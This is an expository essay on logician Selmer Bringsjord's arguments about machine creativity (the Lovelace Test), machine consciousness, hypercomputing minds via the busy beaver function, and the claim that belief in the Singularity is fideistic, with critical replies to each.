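# Selmer Bringsjord on machine creativity, machine consciousness, the Singularity and ethical robots

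## Bringsjord's logicism and the Lovelace Test for machine creativity

Selmer Bringsjord is a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, where he directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Laboratory. He received his doctorate from Brown University in 1987 under the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, with a thesis titled "The Failure of Computationalism", and joined the RPI faculty the same year. He builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reason, but he also argues that no such system will equal the human mind.

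The systems belong to logicist AI, which represents knowledge as formulas in a formal logic and acts on what it can prove from them. Bringsjord illustrates the approach with a textbook exercise in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a paper for a 2001 conference on computer games. A robot explores a grid in which one square hides a monster, and the squares next to the monster smell. The robot stores what it has smelled as formulas, adds the rule that links the smell to the monster, and proves where the monster is before taking another step. Most current AI works differently. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers in them until their outputs fit many examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules.

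In the sceptical part of his work, Bringsjord rejects computationalism, the view that human minds are, or are equivalent to, Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules, and it can run any algorithm. Bringsjord holds that human minds are capable of hypercomputation, which is information processing that computes functions no Turing machine can compute, such as the function that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

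The draft debate book *Will AI Succeed?* assigns Bringsjord the "No" position. Its "Yes" side replies that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument has gained general acceptance. The Lovelace Test instead specifies what a machine would have to do before its own makers should credit it with a mind.

### The complaint against the Turing Test

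In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci objected that this test encourages trickery, and that the programmers know they have only tried to fool people into seeing a mind. A later example is the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a Ukrainian teenager to excuse its flawed English and its ignorance. It fooled 33% of the judges in a 2014 competition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

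The complaint applies more to contests than to Turing. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces the practical "Turing" tests to the early 1990s and interprets the imitation game in Turing's 1950 paper as an illustration within a wider argument.

Bringsjord wanted a harder test because he expected machines to pass the Turing Test, as he conceded in 1992, the year of his book *What Robots Can and Can't Be*. In 2001 he still granted, for the sake of argument, that AI would match a person's linguistic powers. But in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), an interview that dates from about 2021, judging by the age he gives, he said a genuine pass was nowhere in sight. In March 2025, as Johnson reported for the University of California, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much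 more often than they did the actual humans. That result fits his earlier concession better than his later doubts. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such results show only that developers can optimise a model for a very simple version of the test. A perfect imitation should score 50%, so a machine that is judged human more often than people are points to a weakness in the judging. Bringsjord would agree, since he wants long games and no limit on the judge's expertise.

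The replacement test takes its name from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered by asking whether people ever do anything really new and by pointing out that computers often surprise us. Bringsjord and his co-authors found this answer mysterious at best. They argued that a program surprises its author because the author was careless or not clever enough to foresee the result, or because a component failed, and that the program hasn't originated anything in any of these cases.

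The Stanford Encyclopedia sides with Turing. People constantly produce new sentences that suit the occasion in ordinary conversation. If that is origination, the Turing Test already tests for it. Otherwise, the objectors need to explain what more they want, as they try to do with the Lovelace Test.

### The conditions

The test makes origination depend on a relation between an artificial agent A, its output o and the human designer H. In the fuller of the two versions that Bringsjord gives in the conference paper, A passes if and only if:

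1. A outputs o;
2. A produced o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. H cannot explain, from A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions, how A came to produce o, and neither can anyone else who has H's knowledge and resources.

The output o can be of any kind, such as a sentence in a test of conversation or a proof in a test of mathematics. H knows how the program works and what it contains, and may freeze it and inspect its parts. H may spend a month on the explanation, or even a year or two, though Bringsjord thinks anything much longer is unreasonable. A scientist who had watched the designers at every step could stand in for H.

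Bringsjord introduces the test with a program that writes a stunning story, but none of the test's conditions requires the output o to be good. This omission mattered little in 2001, when designers could explain almost everything their programs did. It matters a great deal for neural networks, because their designers often can't explain how they produce their outputs.

### Why BRUTUS fails

Bringsjord and David Ferrucci's own candidate was BRUTUS, a story generator they built over several years for what they called the short short story game. In this game, a person and a machine each receive one sentence, such as the opening of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, and must each write a story of about 500 words. The story with more literary merit wins. BRUTUS fell well short of first-rate human authors, but it could write rather interesting stories about betrayal and self-deception.

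One of its sentences was "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." Ferrucci could say exactly where this came from, though a reader might think it inventive. Research had found that bizarre material holds readers' attention, so the program contained a stock of modifiers marked as bizarre, including "bleeding". BRUTUS formed the sentence by filling in a grammar rule for analogies, which called for a noun phrase, a verb phrase, the word "like", a bizarre modifier and a noun that the program listed as an analogue of the first noun.

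BRUTUS meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its makers can explain the sentence by citing what they put into the knowledge base and the rule that combined it. Bringsjord concludes that any originality in the sentence belongs to Ferrucci.

### What counts as an explanation

BRUTUS is an easy case because its designers can explain individual words in its output. A second example in the same paper is harder. Suppose mathematicians have failed for decades to settle whether a formula follows from certain axioms. Someone gives the axioms and the negation of the formula to OTTER, a theorem-proving program. OTTER derives a contradiction, which proves the formula, and the press celebrates a creative machine. Bringsjord says the machine fails the test because its designer can explain the result perfectly. The knowledge base is the encoded problem, the architecture is a set of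 search algorithms, and the core functions are rules of inference.

That explanation is very general. It does not say why the search reached a contradiction by this route, or why every mathematician who looked had missed it. If such a general explanation is enough, no program will ever pass the test, since a designer can always say that the program took its input and applied its procedures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about both full and schematic explanations. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long and complex program printed 3.16 rather than 3.17, so almost any large program could pass a test that demands full detail. If a schematic explanation is enough to disqualify a machine, it disqualifies people too, because they also take in input, process it and produce output. The entry concludes that the test is trivial unless it specifies a level of explanation at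 which people and machines differ. It adds a smaller worry that the definition may exclude by fiat a machine whose creativity depends on a genuine source of randomness.

A middle standard would require an explanation made of steps that a person can understand as leading to the output. This would suit Bringsjord's two examples. The record of an OTTER run is a chain of inferences, and a patient reader can follow each one as a reason for the next. The record of a BRUTUS run is a series of choices from lists whose purpose its designers can state. Both programs would then fail the test, as Bringsjord intends. But the definition does not contain this standard, and adopting it would help language models pass, because their internal steps are mostly arithmetic that nobody can read in this way.

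"Cannot explain" could mean cannot in practice or cannot in principle. The 2001 version of the test concerns practice, since its designers are real people with a deadline. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), a transcript from an outlet of the Discovery Institute, Bringsjord said that machine learning had made an update necessary and that he would now appeal to an ideal observer. This hypothetical person fully understands everything that went into the system, including details that no single developer could absorb. The machine passes if even this observer cannot explain its output.

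With an ideal observer in place of the real designers, a machine can no longer pass just because its engineering is confusing. But an observer who knows every number in a program could work through the computation by hand and arrive at the output. If that counts as explaining the output, no Turing machine can pass (leaving aside programs that draw on an outside source of chance), and the test merely restates Lovelace's claim. Bringsjord might accept that outcome, since he thinks minds can do more than Turing machines, but the test gives no evidence for this view to someone who doubts it.

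The comparison with people is also uneven. Bringsjord remarked in the same conversation that neuroscientists have "literally no idea" how a page of John Updike's fiction came out of the novelist's brain. That is true of actual neuroscientists, but an ideal observer of Updike's brain might be able to explain it. If the machine's output has to be inexplicable to an ideal observer, Updike's should have to be as well.

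### Neural networks and language models

The 2001 conference paper contains little about learning systems. In it, Bringsjord assumed that optimism about neural networks had passed, though he granted them certain uses and wished well to anyone who hoped to build convincing characters without logic. His definition of the test reflects that assumption, because it refers to an architecture, a knowledge base and core functions, which are the parts of a logicist agent. A language model has no separate knowledge base that H could open and read.

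Read literally, the 2001 conditions are easy for a language model to meet. It produces a poem and can produce others by the same process. Its engineers can inspect every number in it, yet after two years of work they could not account for a line of that poem as Ferrucci accounted for the bleeding suns. They could not fully account for a dull line either, so a dull line would also pass. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) anticipated part of this, arguing that generative models come closer to passing than systems trained on labelled examples, because no expert has supplied the answers beforehand. It proposed a further requirement, that the machine recognise itself as distinct from its creator and claim the work as its own. That requirement would stop a dull sentence from passing by default, but it would test self-recognition rather than origination.

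In his 1950 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include devices whose operation their constructors could not satisfactorily describe because they had used a largely experimental method. He treated this as a normal possibility in engineering, not as a sign of thought.

Bringsjord has given two replies to the charge that black boxes pass the test. The first appears in the second part of Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), where he discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. Nobody can follow how such a network arrives at its move, he said, but people understand the function it approximates. Go is a finite game with a perfect strategy that exhaustive search would find, given enough time. Keeping a car in its lane is also a simple function. This is a fair answer about Go and lane-keeping, although it adds a condition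 that the definition lacks, that the task should have no known algorithm. The answer does not work for language models, because nobody can define the function that takes a request for a story to a good story. Bringsjord said in the same conversation that fiction differs from Go for this reason.

In his second reply, from the interview of about 2021, Bringsjord argued that we know what is inside these systems because engineers set up the learning process and chose the data, which was old. This argument applies to language models, but it explains too little. Knowing how a system learned tells us why it has certain kinds of abilities, whereas condition 3 concerns how it produced a particular output. Similarly, a novelist's teachers may know every book on the syllabus and still be unable to explain how the novel came about.

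Progress in interpretability, the research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network do, bears directly on that condition, because each success gives H part of the missing explanation. On the 2001 reading, a model could therefore pass this year and fail a few years later, once its successors' designers had better tools, even though neither the model nor its poem had changed. It is odd for originality to depend on the date of the test. The ideal observer would remove that dependence, but nobody can consult an ideal observer, and what interpretability has explained so far does not settle what else can be explained in principle.

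### Two later tests

One response is to stop asking what the designer knows. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that the original test is unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build A can also explain o, given time, and can work out what data a learning system would have needed. In Riedl's version, a human evaluator picks a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. The agent passes if the evaluator judges that the result is of that type and meets the constraints, provided that a referee has found the task realistic for an average person. Riedl's sample task is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

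The test also yields a score. Each evaluator sets one constraint, then two, then three, and stops at the agent's first failure. If *nᵢ* is the number of the test at which evaluator *i* stops and |*H*| is the number of evaluators, the score is Σ*nᵢ* / |*H*|. An agent that fails three evaluators at their fourth, sixth and eighth tests scores 6. (Riedl describes this as the mean number of tests passed. Strictly it is one more than that, since it counts the failure, but the ranking of agents stays the same.)

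*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, finds the original test "rather abstract" and notes that Riedl's requires considerable human labour. No story generator could pass Riedl's test in 2014, whereas language models now routinely handle tasks like the one with the talking cat. But Riedl set the bar at amateur level and excluded aesthetic judgement, so a pass shows that a machine can understand and follow a demanding brief, but not whether it originated anything. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) takes a position closer to Bringsjord's than to Riedl's, arguing that evaluating outputs alone could not settle this question because a machine may produce something new without taking part in the process that gives it meaning.

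Mappouras's *Turing Test 2.0* (2025) also addresses where new ideas come from, but its test gives the designer no role. The paper divides a system's information into a functional set *F*, which gives the system abilities, and a non-functional set *N*, which it holds but cannot use. It defines general intelligence as the ability to turn some non-functional information into functional information. For example, when Turing worked on the German Enigma cipher, he knew how the machine worked (*F*) and had the intercepted messages (*N*). He noticed that certain phrases recurred, and this new information (*i*) made decoding much faster. A valid test sets a task that requires *i*, where *i* is in *N* but not in *F*. The system must solve the task consistently, with no help beyond being told whether it has passed or failed. Passing one such test is enough to show general intelligence, but failing one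 does not conclusively rule it out.

Mappouras asked four models of early 2025 to draw a clock showing half past six. All four could describe the correct position of the hands, but none could draw it reliably. Most of the pictures showed the hands near ten and two, as in most photographs of clocks on the web. Requests for a hexagonal stop sign mostly produced octagons. These models are now well out of date, and Mappouras acknowledges a weakness in the method. Nobody outside the companies knows what is in *F*, so the tester has to guess from what is rare online, and a developer could close the gap by adding pictures of clocks.

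### A novel or a theorem

Bringsjord has accepted neither option. When his interviewer asked in 2020 what would convince him that a machine had passed the test, he chose a novel "of the right sort", provided checks showed that nobody had stored the text or passages of it in advance. He did not count problem-solving as origination, even when it surprises people. He ranked "MacGyver" creativity, which means using an artefact made for one purpose to do something completely different, above problem-solving but thought it still fell short.

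In the later interview, Bringsjord asked for a remarkable, unprecedented artefact, and for designers who swear that they have no idea how the machine made it. This adds the requirement of quality that the 2001 definition left out. He also predicted that a machine given one sentence could not write a coherent 500-word story without plagiarising, and that it could not say how many apples (nine) to add to three and five to reach the seventh prime number, and explain why. Language models now do both on request. For the test itself, he asked for a full-length novel or, failing that, anything at the frontiers of mathematics, logic and the other formal sciences. He did not think a machine would manage it.

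The second category includes a hard case for the definition. Suppose a language model proves a conjecture that has been open for decades, and the proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The artefact is remarkable, and nobody could have stored the answer in advance because the problem was open. The case also avoids the guesswork in Mappouras's clock test.

Condition 3 makes the case hard. The Lean version explains why the theorem is true, but not how the model found the argument. For OTTER these two explanations are nearly the same, because the program's search consists of inferences under rules that people gave it. Suppose no engineer gave the language model its strategy for the conjecture. If Bringsjord's general explanation of OTTER is good enough, a similar account of the model's training and computation disqualifies the new proof too. But if H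 must explain how the model found its main ideas, the model has a strong case for passing, at least until interpretability researchers can supply that explanation.

Bringsjord could extend his argument about Go and say that finding proofs is a task with a known algorithm. In a sense he would be right, because a computer that lists every possible proof from a fixed set of axioms, shortest first, will eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one, although the wait may be hopelessly long. But exhaustive search is just as impractical in Go, and Bringsjord still counted it against AlphaGo. If the same objection applies to proofs, it also rules out those by human mathematicians, and the frontier of mathematics can no longer serve as his standard. He would have to require the invention of new axioms and concepts instead, or return to novel-writing. Novel-writing is safer for him because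 a computer can check a proof mechanically, whereas he has argued that no algorithm can decide whether a story is interesting.

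## Arguments against machine consciousness and for minds beyond computation

Bringsjord argues that no machine can have experiences, and that human minds do information processing that no Turing machine can do. Neither claim depends on how well machines write novels, and neither implies the other. A machine could match every human ability without feeling anything, and a creature might feel pain even if it computed no more than a pocket calculator.

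Bringsjord uses "consciousness" in two senses. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to have a headache. Cognitive consciousness is his term for the logical structure of what an agent believes, knows and intends, including about itself, leaving experience aside. For example, if you know that you promised to call your brother and believe that he is still waiting, a logician can write both as formulas. Bringsjord thinks that engineers can build this structure into a machine, but that the machine will still feel nothing.

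### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Bringsjord (1999), in *The zombie attack on the computational conception of mind*, turned this idea against computationalism. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If computationalism is true, having an experience is nothing more than carrying out a certain computation, so anything that carries out that computation must have the experience.
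2. A being could carry out the same computations as a person and have no experience.
3. Therefore, computationalism is false.

The argument does not require zombies to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, the question is whether they are possible in some broader sense. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle supports premise 2. Surgeons replace a patient's failing brain, piece by piece, with silicon chips that process information in the same way. The patient goes on talking normally while her experience fades to nothing. If this story is coherent, the processing can occur without the experience.

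In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, part of a symposium to which Bringsjord also contributed, Dennett (1995) denies that such stories are coherent. He argues that people who claim to imagine a zombie have not imagined it in enough detail. Searle's patient, for example, will compare today's headache with last week's and worry about whether the operation has dulled her feelings. Dennett thinks that once we include all the processing behind those remarks, nothing further is left to take away, while Bringsjord thinks something is. No experiment can decide between them, because a zombie would by definition pass every behavioural test.

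Premise 2 requires less than some other zombie arguments do. A zombie argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, requires a zombie that matches a person atom for atom. Bringsjord's zombie only has to match the person's computations and can be made of anything. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the biology of the brain, as Searle does, can therefore accept the premise.

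The conclusion is also weaker than Bringsjord's belief that phenomenal consciousness is impossible for a mere machine. If a law of nature linked certain computations to experience, a computer running the right program would have experiences, even though zombies would be logically possible and computationalism in the strict sense of premise 1 would be false. Bringsjord tries to rule this out by arguing that zombies are physically possible too. That is much harder to establish by thought experiment, since we cannot learn the laws of nature by imagining a zombie.

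### The billion-dollar offer

In 2007 Bringsjord approached the matter from the engineer's side, in an article titled *Offer: One Billion Dollars for a Conscious Robot. If You're Honest, You Must Decline*. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An honest engineer accepts an order only with some idea of how to fill it.
2. To build a property into a robot, an engineer must specify it in third-person terms, meaning terms that anyone can check, such as inputs, outputs and formulas. Programs and circuit designs contain nothing else.
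3. Nobody can specify phenomenal consciousness in third-person terms.
4. Therefore, an honest engineer must decline the order.

Dennett would reject premise 3, since he thinks a full account of what the brain does leaves nothing out. Premise 2 looks weaker now than it did in 2007. Engineers set up a language model's training without specifying most of the model's abilities, and find out afterwards what it can do. Evolution produced conscious animals without any specification. A company might therefore build a conscious robot by accident.

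It still could not honestly promise one, because neither the company nor the buyer would know how to check what was delivered. The argument is a good reason to refuse the contract, but it does not show that the robot is impossible.

### The Chinese Room

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person doesn't understand any of the messages. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer also just follows rules for symbols.

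Bringsjord defends this conclusion against William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, who wrote the "Yes" side of their proposed debate book. They have disagreed for decades. In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) objected to one of Bringsjord's arguments against computationalism.

Searle's argument assumes that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, can't produce semantics, the connection between symbols and what they mean. Rapaport (2018), in *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, replies that it can. He defines syntax as the study of relations among the members of one set, and semantics as the study of relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for. If we combine the two sets, the relations between words and things become relations among members of one set, which makes them syntactic. Rapaport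 thinks this happens in the brain. Some neuron firings represent objects in the world, and others represent the concepts and words we use to understand those objects, but all belong to one network.

Bringsjord answered that this only expresses "the faith of computationalist materialists". His example of real understanding was hearing the person at the grill shout that our fragrant burger is done. Rapaport insists that his account covers this case, because the shout, the smell and the concept of a burger all reach us as activity in the same network.

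Rapaport's reply challenges Searle's side. The brain has access to the burger only through its own signals, so anyone who denies that internal relations are enough for a computer to understand should explain what more the neurons have. But the reply does not show that the relations are enough. Combining two sets changes how we classify the relations between them, and a computationalist still has to argue that a system with such relations understands anything. The smell of the burger also raises the issue of phenomenal consciousness again, which, according to the zombie argument, a system could lack even with all the right relations.

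In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport points out that some simulations are the real thing. A computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good. Understanding may be like composing in this respect, but Bringsjord would say that feeling is not.

### The busy beaver function

The arguments so far concern experience and understanding, but Bringsjord's case for hypercomputation is about what minds can work out, so mathematics is more directly relevant to it.

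The physicist Roger Penrose had already offered a well-known argument that minds exceed Turing machines. He supposes that a program A captures every method mathematicians use to show that computations never halt, and that A halts only when the computation it examines runs forever. By applying A to a version of itself, he constructs a computation that never halts, although A cannot establish this. Penrose concludes that our methods go beyond A, because we have just established that the computation never halts.

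Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen rejected this argument in their book *Superminds* (2003), even though they shared its conclusion that minds exceed Turing machines. Kellett (2005) reports their objection in *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised. Penrose treats A, which takes two numbers as input, as identical to a program that takes one. Kellett repairs this with an intermediate program that behaves the same way. The larger problem is that we know the constructed computation never halts only if we know that A makes no mistakes, and a program that captured all our methods might be too complicated for us to know that.

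Bringsjord's own argument uses the busy beaver function Σ(*n*), which the mathematician Tibor Rado introduced in 1962. Some Turing machines with *n* states and only the symbols 0 and 1 halt when started on a tape full of 0s, and others run forever. Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that any of the halting machines leaves on its tape. Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, gives the first values as Σ(1) = 1, Σ(2) = 4, Σ(3) = 6 and Σ(4) = 13. For five states, the best machine then known left 4,098.

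No Turing machine computes Σ. Suppose one did, turning a row of *n* 1s into a row of Σ(*n*) 1s. We could then build a larger machine that writes *n* 1s on a blank tape, doubles the row, runs the supposed machine on the result and adds one more 1. Writing the first row takes *n* states, and everything else takes a fixed number of states, *c*, that doesn't depend on *n*. The larger machine therefore has *n* + *c* states and leaves a row of length Σ(2*n*) + 1. But when *n* is at least *c*, this machine has at most 2*n* states, and by definition no machine of that size can leave more than Σ(2*n*) 1s, so the supposed machine cannot exist.

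### From the function to the mind

*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), by Bringsjord and colleagues, moves from this function to the human mind. With the steps written out, the argument is:

1. People have worked out the first values of Σ.
2. If the human mind can compute Σ(*n*), it can eventually compute Σ(*n* + 1).
3. So the human mind can compute Σ(*n*) for every *n*.
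4. No Turing machine can do this.
5. Therefore, the human mind is not a Turing machine.

Hertel describes the computationalism under attack as the view that every person is a Turing machine whose complexity does not exceed some fixed limit *k*. The limit matters because a larger machine can always produce a larger value. Without it, a computationalist could say that mathematicians become bigger machines as they learn.

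The argument depends on Premise 2, and the fifth value offers a way to test it. There are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, five-state machines. The record holder, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock published in 1990, halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 ones. To prove that no machine beats it, someone had to show that every other machine either halts with at most 4,098 ones or never halts. Hertel applied standard methods, which left 1,676,482 machines undecided. His program then proved that 1,468,620 of these never halt by finding repeating patterns on their tapes. He called this progress "a bit more evidence" for hypercomputing minds.

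In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the record holder is the champion, so Σ(5) = 4,098. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole proof. People had gone from finding the fourth value to finding the fifth, as premise 2 predicts.

But this success is poor evidence for hypercomputation. Any single value of Σ is computable, since a trivial machine can print 4,098 1s and stop. A Turing machine could also find the proof that this value is correct, by exhaustive search if necessary. No Turing machine can give the right value for every *n*, but finding five values is very little evidence that humans can. The people involved also relied on computers for most of the work.

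Kellett had drawn the opposite lesson from a similar project. Kellett's programs left 98 five-state machines undecided, so Kellett inspected diagrams of their behaviour to confirm that they never halt. The thesis calls this human reasoning "above the Turing limit", arguing that visual reasoning cannot be reduced to symbols. Unlike Rado's machines, Kellett's either write a symbol or move along the tape at each step, but not both, so the result is not the Σ(5) of 2024. For Rado's format, the Coq proof put the reasoning about every stubborn machine into symbols, which makes it hard to believe that such cases require a visual ability no computer can match.

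Myers wrote in *The Quantum Record* that with the fifth value settled, the hunt can begin for the sixth. There is a strong reason to doubt Premise 2's implication that this hunt and every later one will succeed. A Turing machine can be designed to list the theorems of standard set theory, on which nearly all mathematics rests, and to halt if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts. But a theorem of Kurt Gödel shows that a consistent set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

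Anyone who knew the longest run of any halting machine of that size could settle the question by running the machine that long. Standard set theory therefore cannot prove what the longest run is, and a similar limit applies to Σ. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson lists whether this already happens at 20 states as an open question.

To go on forever, mathematicians would repeatedly need new axioms, and would have to know each time that those axioms were true. Gödel thought something like this might be possible. He suggested that the number of states a mind can be in might grow without limit as the mind develops. *A new Gödelian argument* tries to make that intuition precise, and describes the result as "formidable, not conclusive". But someone who thinks the mind is a Turing machine of limited complexity has no reason to grant premise 2, since that premise already attributes to the mind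 a power that no such machine has.

Human progress also fits a weaker kind of process. Rapaport notes that some forms of computing beyond Turing machines, such as trial and error, are well understood and consistent with the usual account of what is computable. An ordinary computer can run all the *n*-state machines side by side and report the highest score so far. Its reports will eventually settle on Σ(*n*), but nobody can tell from them which correction is the last. Similarly, the correct fifth value was on record for 34 years before anyone proved it was final.

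Bringsjord gave other grounds for his view in Multiverses' *Hypercomputation*, a 2024 interview. He said that people hypercompute non-consciously when they tax their minds enough, and he recalled an argument with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Turing machines compute only a vanishingly small share of the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, and Bringsjord found it very odd that a mind confined to that share could prove theorems about the rest. It is not so odd, because the proof about Σ above establishes a fact about an uncomputable function in a few lines that a computer could check, without computing a single value. AI systems on ordinary computers now prove research-level theorems too, so the ability to prove such theorems is not a sign of hypercomputation.

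*The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), by Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas, argues from what people could possibly do rather than from what they have achieved. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem, which is to tell which programs eventually stop. But we can imagine a person who solves it by carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time. People could therefore do something that Turing machines could not, so they are not Turing machines. The difficulty is that we can imagine a computer doing the same. That computer would no longer count as a Turing machine, but the imagined person would be just as unlike any actual person.

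Rapaport points out in the debate draft that no argument of this kind has gained general acceptance. That does not refute Bringsjord, since a sound argument can go unrecognised. But Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed, and the busy beaver argument does not provide one, given the problem with premise 2.

### Robots that pass a test of self-consciousness

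Although Bringsjord thinks machines can't be conscious, his laboratory builds robots that pass tests for consciousness. He calls this approach Psychometric AI. It replaces questions such as "Can robots be self-conscious?" with whether engineers can build a robot that passes a particular test.

An early example was Cogito, a robot built for the mirror test, in which an animal sees a mark on its own head in a mirror and tries to remove it. Cogito reasoned from rules that its programmers had written. Under these rules, an agent that twice makes the same movements as Cogito at the same time is Cogito's reflection. If the reflection has a red splotch on its head, so does Cogito, and wiping its own forehead will remove the splotch.

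The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test in 2005, as part of what he called the knowledge game. Three agents each receive one of five pills, of which three are harmless and two make the taker unable to speak. The tester asks each agent which kind it received and accepts no answer without a proof. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, describes running this test in 2015 with three small humanoid Nao robots.

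The researchers tapped sensors on the robots' heads instead of giving them pills, and secretly muted two of them. They then asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot ran a theorem prover to try to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill. None could, so all three tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. That robot detected its own voice, added this fact to its knowledge base and ran the prover again. Under the rules, a robot that takes a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards. It had spoken, so it had not taken one. It said, "Sorry, I know now!" and reported that it had found a proof.

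The robot's logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. It also has a special symbol for "I", because a belief about oneself differs from a belief about a named individual. If John Smith has amnesia, he can know that he is hungry without knowing that John Smith is hungry. Similarly, the robot has to represent that *it* spoke, not just that some robot did.

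According to Floridi, an agent that passes has met some of the structural requirements for self-consciousness. Bringsjord and colleagues claim no more than this. They state in a disclaimer that Bringsjord does not believe the robots are self-conscious, since he thinks true self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness. They add that he regards all such machines as zombies and that some of his co-authors may disagree.

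Even the structural claim needs care, because the programmers supplied the rule linking the pill to silence, along with the symbol for "I". A much simpler program could pass by playing the right sentence whenever its microphone picked up its own voice. In a simulated version, the software did not detect its voice. The researchers gave it the formula stating that it had spoken, and a person had to ask the question again. The robots would also fail the Lovelace Test, because their designers can explain every step. The experiment does show that a logic-based robot can use a fact about itself in a proof. The team considers this necessary for moral competence, since a robot cannot discuss blame unless it can represent that it, and not someone else, performed an action.

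A single pass-or-fail test does not measure degrees of consciousness. *The Theory of Cognitive Consciousness, and Λ (Lambda)* (2020), by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, addresses this with Λ, which is meant to measure the degree of cognitive consciousness in a person or machine. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), Bringsjord's laboratory, also includes a 2018 chapter that worked towards axioms for consciousness and a 2019 paper that introduced Λ.

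Unlike Φ, the measure used in integrated information theory, Λ is not supposed to track experience itself. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu apply Λ to a fictional character, Edgar Allan Poe's detective Auguste Dupin. Dupin reasons about what other people believe and intend, and a logician can write that reasoning down. But he has no experiences, because he does not exist, so a high Λ cannot be evidence that a machine has any.

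## The argument that belief in the Singularity is fideistic

A machine without experiences could still outthink every human, so the arguments about consciousness don't settle whether such machines will arrive. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello address that question in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). They define the Singularity as the arrival on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than humans, and use S for the proposition that this will happen within a century. They consider a century generous because the forecasters they cite mostly predicted dates between 2000 and 2030.

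Bringsjord and his co-authors conclude that people who believe S lack adequate grounds and are therefore fideists, but they do not deny S itself. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe certain momentous claims despite little or no evidence. Some religious thinkers, such as Søren Kierkegaard, have taken this view of faith, but Bringsjord and his co-authors doubt that it deserves a hearing in science and engineering.

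### What would count as good grounds

The argument begins with a class of events that are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". An event is weighty if rational people would significantly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning that it had happened or was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can see yet, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. The chapter's main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. Bringsjord and his co-authors say that the Singularity shares these three properties with the miracles, and that the same standards of belief apply to both, though they do not call the Singularity supernatural.

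To grade the evidence they use a nine-point scale from Roderick Chisholm, Bringsjord's doctoral supervisor. It runs from "certainly false" to "certain". At the midpoint a claim is counterbalanced, which means that a rational person would not bet for it or against it. Four grades lie above the midpoint:

- **probable**, which is not enough to convict someone of murder;
- **beyond reasonable doubt**, which roughly is enough;
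- **evident**, which mostly covers what we perceive, such as a cup on the desk in front of us;
- **certain**, which covers truths of logic and claims such as "I exist".

Rationalism, in the chapter's sense, requires a formally valid argument for any weighty, unseen and temporally removed claim. The premises must be certain under strong rationalism, at least evident under moderate rationalism, and only probable under weak rationalism. Empiricism requires direct perception of the being or event, perhaps extended by valid deduction. A fideist believes such a claim even though every argument for it has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

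Bringsjord and his co-authors are strong rationalists, and they do not mean the comparison with religion as an insult to it. Bringsjord is a Christian. In the Mind Matters interview of about 2021, he recalled telling participants at a life-extension symposium that his plan to live forever was far more plausible than theirs, because a credible proof of God's existence would get him further than their technology had got them.

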